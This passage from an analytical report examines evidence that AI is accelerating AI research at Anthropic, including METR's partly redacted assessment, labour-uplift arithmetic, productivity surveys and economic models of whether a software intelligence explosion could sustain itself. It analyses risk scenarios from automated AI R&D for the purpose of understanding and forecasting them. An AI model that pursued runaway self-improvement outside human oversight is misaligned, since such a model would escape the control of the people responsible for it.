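Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The analyst can't observe ability or difficulty directly and has to estimate both from the same answers. When a model's score on a test rises from 90 to 95 percent, its ability has risen a lot if the last few questions are far harder than the rest, but only a little if they are slightly harder.

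METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it assumed difficulty was distributed. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This uncertainty grows as models approach perfect scores, as Anthropic's models increasingly do.

METR also gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes models from all developers. It suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

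The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. METR could include models that Anthropic never released, dating each from when most employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also make it much harder to defend the view that there was a single jump when the Mythos model arrived in spring 2026, with no lasting change in pace. Data from the public models alone could fit that view.

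dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. If that is what happened, part of the measured doubling was a one-off gain.

METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said staff now test far more ideas with AI's help, including kinds of experiments they used to skip because the programming alone took a day or two.

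If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the same share means AI adds about a quarter of the old pace.

METR also found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, holding back progress at the company.

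### An earlier acceleration without much help from AI

AI progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests.

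Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, gave the best predictions across these three measures. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct solutions. Ability jumped immediately when these models appeared, and their line rises two to three times as fast as the earlier one. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate.

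The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work.

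A new training method can produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found without much help from AI agents, which still did little research when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Reasoning models alone can't explain METR's result, because they already existed for about a year of its comparison period. But a further improvement in the same kind of training could explain some of it, and so could an unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025. Determining AI's share of the acceleration therefore requires evidence from inside the company as well as the benchmark trend.

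### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this material could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

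The doubling is a measurement with a wide margin of error, but outsiders can examine the index scores and argue about the trend, as dprkay did. They can't check the guess that AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, because it is a judgement by people who saw documents that nobody else can see, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

This judgement is more credible because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and disclosed where the redactions mattered. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it notes that criticising redactions could affect that access. Anthropic's interests were mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want evidence of fast progress, but its chief executive was also asking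 the industry to slow down.

METR was once able to compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing further gains. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators.

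In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated how much AI was speeding up AI research. This single comparison suggests that published figures may be too low, but the redacted evidence could also contain reasons for doubt, and METR says that much of it has more than one plausible interpretation.

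### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, tried to infer the labour uplift from the published result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts with AI progress that has doubled in speed and works backwards:

1. **Software must improve two to three times as fast.** AI progress depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the software. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so better software has to supply all the extra progress. Cotra's central figure is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
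2. **Labour must rise four to nine times.** Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so doubling their work does not double software progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. The speed of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experiment compute, and with no extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up.
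3. **The uplift has to keep growing.** Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips used to make up for this, but at the new pace they are no longer enough. Cotra therefore guesses that the uplift is now about 10, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible.

The arithmetic in the first step assumes that each point gained on the index corresponds to the same percentage increase in effective compute. Suppose more computing power and better software each used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still adds one, software must add three, which is three times as much as before. If software used to add two units and computing power one, doubling the total requires software to add five, or 2.5 times as much as before.

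The same method can be applied to the whole range that METR considered unsurprising, and to the lower figure from all developers. The calculations below leave out the third step and treat AI as the cause of the whole acceleration:

| Speed of AI progress relative to before | Labour uplift if software used to supply half of progress | Labour uplift if software used to supply two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
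| 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 |

The second step squares the software speed-up, so moderate uncertainty about AI progress becomes very large uncertainty about labour. For a doubled pace, METR's guess that AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration reduces the uplift from between 6 and 9 to between 5 and 7.

The assumption that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally is even more important. Tripling the speed of software progress takes 5.2 times as much labour if labour has twice the weight of computing power, but 27 times as much if it has half the weight. The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up, at least in part, for scarce computing power. If it can't, the necessary uplift could be higher.

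Extra compute for experiments would have the opposite effect, because researchers would need less help from AI to produce the same acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show whether Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

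The last step follows from the growth equation, in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If software now improves three times as fast, researchers reach in one year the problems they would otherwise have reached in three, but with only one year of hiring and new chips, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra raises the figure from between 4 and 9 to about 10 as a rough allowance for this.

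Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes for everyone else. This is also different from giving each researcher nine assistants, who would need instructions and get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

A few months earlier, in April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a literal fourfold uplift very unlikely. Such an uplift would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having its technical staff fit four hours of work without AI into every hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Cotra's calculation puts a fourfold uplift near the bottom of its range, but is too uncertain to show that the uplift is above four.

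### What the companies count

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her figure of 10. But METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the companies' other measures of AI's contribution also need careful interpretation.

Claude's share of Anthropic's new code rose from above 80 percent in May 2026 to over 90 percent in September. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's October securities filing reported that the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

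The jump from 8 to 45 shows that code output is only loosely related to progress, since nobody suggests that Anthropic's models began improving more than five times as fast from one quarter to the next. When code becomes easier to produce, people ask for more of it, including tools and tests that would not previously have been worth an engineer's time.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to the time it saves. If researchers used to spend 30 percent of their time writing code and AI now writes all of it instantly, they can do only about 1.4 times as much research as before. They may also have to spend time checking the AI's code. In a study of a standard programming benchmark included in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

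In another note, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code output still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective amount of labour. For example, if coding has a weight of one-third in research labour and a formula like the one in Cotra's second step applies, eight times as much coding doubles effective labour.

Tests on particular tasks also show rapid improvement. Anthropic says Claude succeeded at 76 percent of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A real training run would gain much less if engineers had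 already optimised its code.

Anthropic also estimated that AI led 26 percent of its research in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent earlier in the year. Its own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work. This share is more relevant to how much AI speeds up research than a count of code is, but it doesn't measure the speedup. Some of the AI-led work may consist of inexpensive experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, and AI could make human researchers much faster even if it led none of the research.

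OpenAI found that its agents do more of every kind of research work, but this likewise doesn't show how much faster the research goes. The company also said in July that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI did not mention this in the 81-page document it published about the model. Several weeks could be a large part of one project but a small part of a company's yearly research, so the claim is little help in estimating the overall speed-up.

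### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

The best-known evidence that self-reported speedups can be wrong comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on tasks in software they knew, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them faster.

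That trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's agents, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But the developers' mistake is still easy to make, because people who watch an agent produce code in seconds can overlook the time they spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting the result.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, but later judged the results unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. If those developers were the ones who benefited most from AI, the experiment would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to join. Some developers ran several agents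 at once, which made it unclear how much time they spent on each task.

The second experiment therefore doesn't give a good estimate of the current effect. Developers' growing reluctance to work without AI suggests that they find it much more useful than before, but the first trial shows why their opinion isn't enough to establish how much AI speeds them up.

Company surveys have the same weakness. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the broad answer categories, and cited its own research showing that people answer such questions badly. The poll that produced the figure of 12 was even less formal, because staff voted with emoji reactions. Even an accurate answer would describe the work people already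 do with AI, but not the time they spend waiting for a training run.

### Whole research projects

Agents do much worse when they have to run an open-ended project alone. Kirgis and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology*, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a strong unpublished research paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the question.

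The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about AI models that make predictions from tables, and how to detect when new data differ from what such a model can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and more money to rent chips for experiments.

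The graders rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents had trouble deciding what to do. The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried a few warning signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which one grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly found serious faults in the drafts, but the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same basic design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

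A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own methods. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that a separate study by Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories also found defects, with research integrity problems in 114 of 135 papers written by AI, and that none met all the criteria set by scientists.

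AI could have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic despite these failures, because it mainly helps people do research there. An agent that can build and run an experiment in an afternoon is very useful to a researcher who knows which experiment to run, even if the agent would have chosen a bad one itself. But if agents can't recognise a failed approach and start again, people still have to do so, and their time limits how much AI can speed up research.

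How much this matters depends on what kind of research improves frontier models. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of that research addresses open-ended questions and how much improves well-defined measures, such as the speed of a training run. Agents are already strong at the second kind. If it makes up most of AI development, agents could take over much of the process while still writing poor conference papers.

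### Data that would settle the size of the effect

The most useful missing figure is how much training compute Anthropic needs to reach a fixed level of ability with each new version of its software. It would measure software progress directly, without the uncertain conversion from index points in Cotra's first step. A record of how much compute went to experiments would show how much of that progress came from extra chips. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, so at least part of this information exists, but Anthropic redacted them.

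To measure AI's own contribution, a company could give its newest internal model to randomly chosen research teams several weeks before the others. Every team would keep the older models, so nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that was the main problem in METR's second developer experiment. The company could then compare how much each team improved training efficiency. This comparison would miss discoveries that spread between teams and would cover only the gain from the newest model. But repeating the experiment with each new model would give a far better estimate than staff polls.

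Similar records from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether the doubling is general or partly reflects a slow earlier period at Anthropic. Researchers also need harder tests, including some that a computer can't grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

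Another year of index scores would help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. The recent trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. If Mythos was a one-off improvement, the yearly gain should fall back towards 15 points. If AI has permanently doubled the pace, the gain should stay near 29. If each better model speeds up work on the next, the gain should keep rising.

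## Whether harder ideas and limited computing power stop the feedback

Anthropic may be improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the pace may not keep rising. A single boost to research would speed up progress once, and harder problems would then slow it again. The feedback can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up the next round of research more than the growing difficulty slows it. Research also needs things that better software can't supply, above all chips to run experiments on.

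### How much harder each advance gets

Economists have good evidence that ideas generally get harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that steady progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken more and more research. AI research will probably get harder too. Whether this stops the feedback depends on whether r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is above 1.

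To estimate r, researchers count how many times efficiency and research effort each doubled over some past period. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, while research effort doubles every twelve. Efficiency then doubles 1.5 times a year and effort doubles once, so r is 1.5.

The data for this division are poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, had no count of the people working on each kind of AI, so they used the number of published papers. For software efficiency they had only an average growth rate, which they assumed was constant. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. The estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning,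 in which a system learns from rewards, runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

They also used a more direct measure, OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. If computing has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year. Those figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

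Both methods miss research that spills over from elsewhere. The transformer, the design behind current language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill think the omission probably makes r look too low for OpenAI. Academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the simple model can also overstate the case for an explosion, because it gives a field's own researchers too much credit when advances elsewhere produced some of the field's progress.

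Computer chess has much better data on output, since programs have ratings that researchers can follow over time. Tadepalli's comparison of published figures gives an estimate of 0.83 for chess, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.12. The field with the best output data therefore has a central estimate below 1. Chess programs have little in common with language models, and the interval includes values above 1, but the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the figure of 1.89.

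Chan and colleagues see errors in both directions in the estimates of r. The numbers of researchers and chips grew together in the past, so some of the gains that these estimates credit to research may have depended on the extra chips. If the stock of chips were fixed, r would then be lower. Most estimates also cover only pre-training, and including improvements in post-training and agent tools would raise r. Bloom and his co-authors measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people, whereas a software-driven explosion needs a high enough return to labour alone.

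The equation itself may also fail when growth is very fast. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the research workforce could grow a thousandfold in a few years, and nobody has observed what happens then.

### More tasks and cheaper work

A single r also combines two kinds of progress that Tadepalli separates. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

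Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 artificial ones. If AI comes to need only a thousandth of the computing power but learns no new tasks, the company can run a million artificial researchers, but the tasks that only the 100 people can do delay the rest of the work. If AI learns nearly every task but needs as much computing power as before, the same 1,000 artificial researchers have to cover far more kinds of work. In both cases, progress speeds up for a while and then slows. In the long run, either AI's efficiency or the range of tasks it can do limits the rate of progress, whichever improves more slowly.

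An explosion therefore requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

Efficiency returns = λη / β

Capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

As before, λ measures how much extra parallel research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The other terms are new:

- **η** (eta) is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of AI technology rises by 1 percent.
- **μ** (mu) is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks when technology rises by 1 percent.
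- **σ** (sigma) is how easily extra work on one research task can make up for too little work on another. The higher it is, the less the remaining human tasks hold back the rest, and the easier the capability condition is to meet.

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, but the efficiency ratio is one growth rate divided by another. Tadepalli estimates that the computing power AI needs to do the same work falls about 2.5-fold a year, and that research staff at frontier developers grow about 2.4-fold a year. On the logarithmic scale he uses, those rates are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

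The capability ratio takes more steps:

1. The time horizon of leading models, the length of task they complete half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. About 46 percent of that growth came from better software. The rest came from larger training runs, which stop growing if the stock of chips is fixed.
3. From how long people took over 96 of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work.
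4. He divides the resulting rate of automation by the growth in research staff, and adjusts for tasks that can partly make up for one another, using a σ of 0.61.

The resulting capability returns are 3.45. Each doubling of research effort cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5, far more than the condition requires.

The third step is uncertain. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, so they provide little evidence about projects that last for months. If the estimate uses all the tasks longer than one hour, instead of only those longer than four, the 60 percent falls to about 30 percent. The capability returns then fall to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

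To allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from the ranges in the published evidence:

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Both (an explosion) | | | 49 percent |

In another 37 percent of draws, only the capability condition held, so slow efficiency gains prevented the explosion. The typical draw had capability returns of 2.01, well below the central estimate, because the ranges for steps 3 and 4 extend much further down than up. The 49 percent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and other equally reasonable ranges would change it. He says it is not the probability of an explosion.

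The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Learning exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs exactly would remove only 24 percent. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happened 85 percent of the time in the fifth with the fastest.

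One reason is that efficiency returns are so close to 1 that small changes matter. Another is that the sources disagree widely about the rate. Tadepalli combines four estimates. Three of them would put efficiency returns above 1 on their own, but the fourth would put them far below it:

| Evidence on efficiency | Yearly gain | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices for running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
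| Compute needed to pre-train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Improvements in language models that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

He gives the first estimate half the weight because it comes closest to the cost of running artificial researchers, which the model uses as an input. But the estimate relies on a small number of models over about a year and a half.

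Several other choices could change the result. The data on staff and efficiency come from different periods. The model counts an AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also includes the computing power that runs artificial researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments. That need could stop an explosion even if both ratios were well above 1.

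### Gains that need larger training runs

The lowest of the four efficiency estimates comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of that gain came from changes that help more in larger training runs, such as the transformer, which helps relatively little in small ones.

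If most software progress is like this, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with this formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit from the better algorithms.

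But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to get larger. A company that couldn't buy more chips would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the ones it had, as university groups with little computing power already do. Past data can't show how much such a search would find, because no frontier developer has had to rely on one.

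### Computing power for experiments

Frontier developers spend a lot on experiments. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research, according to Ho and Whitfill. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 percent of the company's research and development computing power that year went to final training runs, and that most of the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. AI agents that do research now compete with these experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

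How much this matters depends on substitutability, or how easily more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. A researcher with few chips can think longer about which experiment to run, design it better or test the idea on a smaller model. If these methods work well, a huge artificial workforce can make fast progress on the chips it has, but otherwise most of the workforce waits for results.

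The usual formula for combining two inputs that matter equally is

research = (½ × labour^s + ½ × compute^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ now measures the substitutability of labour and compute, rather than of different tasks. If both start at 1 and compute stays there, extra labour multiplies research by the following amounts:

| Substitutability (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
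|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is 0, extra labour doesn't help without more chips. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour helps up to a ceiling, and if σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier developers. They looked at how companies responded when compute got cheaper relative to salaries, because companies should switch heavily to the cheaper one if labour and compute replace each other easily. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

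They made the estimate in two ways:

- The simple version treats compute as compute, whatever the size of the models. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute.
- The frontier version counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run a company could afford. Training runs grew so much that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computing itself got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing anyway, as if they couldn't do without it. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

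The same 27 observations support an intelligence explosion or rule one out, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The simple version, which leaves out the size of training runs, has better data, but if it were correct, adding that variable shouldn't have reversed the result.

The frontier version has a serious flaw, which they acknowledge. They had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years. One news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of what it spent on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run each year is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption fixes it at one-third. They needed that number to vary, because they were trying to estimate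 how companies responded to changes in it. Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments also makes one-third look doubtful, although the two figures may define research differently.

The simple version's estimate of σ is uncertain too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all such checks, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though the difference is within the margin of error.

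A σ just below 1 may still allow a large speed-up in research. By their analysis, growth can then keep accelerating indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. But the ceiling on research effort can be high. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 puts it at roughly 300 times the original effort. At a σ of 0.83, Tom Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take twelve days. Harder ideas would eventually slow this down, since research effort could no longer grow, but a great deal could happen first. At a σ of 0.5, the ceiling is only twice the original effort, and there would be no explosion.

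Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1. There is no ceiling, but each percentage increase in labour counts only in proportion to labour's weight. They put that weight at one-third, so r has to be above 3 instead of 1. Equivalently, r can be divided by 3 and compared with 1. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates also end up below 1. The top of the language-model interval is only just above the threshold, at 1.07. This adjustment is probably the most damaging argument against a software-driven explosion, because it applies even if compute isn't an absolute bottleneck, as long as compute is as important as the companies' budgets suggest.

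It is still unclear whether experiments have to grow with frontier models. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a company that learns as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, and can therefore run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. But they point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion occurs. Artificial researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. That is plausible, since such prediction is a skill like any other, but nobody has shown it.

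Forethought proposes another way round the limit. Better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run more and more of them. This works for experiments of a fixed size, but not if each test has to be near the size of the latest training run, because, as Chan and colleagues note, the same algorithms improve the experiments and the training run in equal proportion. A company with enough computing power for three full-sized tests a year could still run only three.

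### A threshold of 15 percent per index point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids some of these problems by asking how much a slightly better model would have to help research for the feedback to sustain itself. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiplies three quantities:

1. **How much software efficiency rises with research effort.** Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.
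2. **How much the index rises with software efficiency.** A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. This figure comes from the effect of training compute on the index, and it assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
3. **How much research effort rises with the index.** There is almost no direct evidence on this.

The feedback sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. With the first two figures, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for that to happen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

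The actual gain seems to have been smaller. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, while reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the return was probably below 9 percent.

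Cotra's later guess that AI multiplies labour at Anthropic by 10 does not appear to reach it, because that figure covers only labour. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, as she assumes, ten times the labour produces about 3.2 times the research. Spread over the same 16 points, that is about 7.5 percent a point, and newer models have gained further points since.

The return per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. Early models hardly helped with research, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that the return increases with each point. For example, if productivity had doubled over the last four points, the recent return would be 19 percent a point, which would already be enough.

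Like Tadepalli's model, the threshold is very sensitive to the rate of efficiency progress. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and a return of 9 percent would exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster lately, as companies devote more chips to running agents, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation therefore gives some reason to think that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it can't show how far away that point was.

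### The months a training run takes

Large training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of AI builds on the last and needs a new three-month run, a company can produce at most four generations a year, however many researchers it has.

The limit is weaker than it looks, because many improvements don't need a full training run. Developers can keep improving the same base model through post-training, or give it better tools. Engineers can also reduce the computing power an existing model needs, which immediately lets a company run more copies of it. These improvements could keep the feedback going between large runs, though it isn't clear how far a company can improve one base model.

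More efficient training could also shorten the runs. If training becomes three times as efficient, a run that took three months can produce an equally good model in one. If the first run takes three months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, four runs take a little over eight months instead of twelve. But efficiency then has to rise by a third each time just to match the previous model, and by more than that to improve on it. For comparison, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent reduced the training time of a language model by 1 percent in 2025. Today's agents are much stronger, but they would have to find many gains of that size in every generation.

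Ord's work on generation times suggests that training time is more likely to limit the speed of an intelligence explosion than to prevent one. A company could also choose between frequent small improvements and rarer large ones, depending on which brought faster progress.

### Tasks that resist automation

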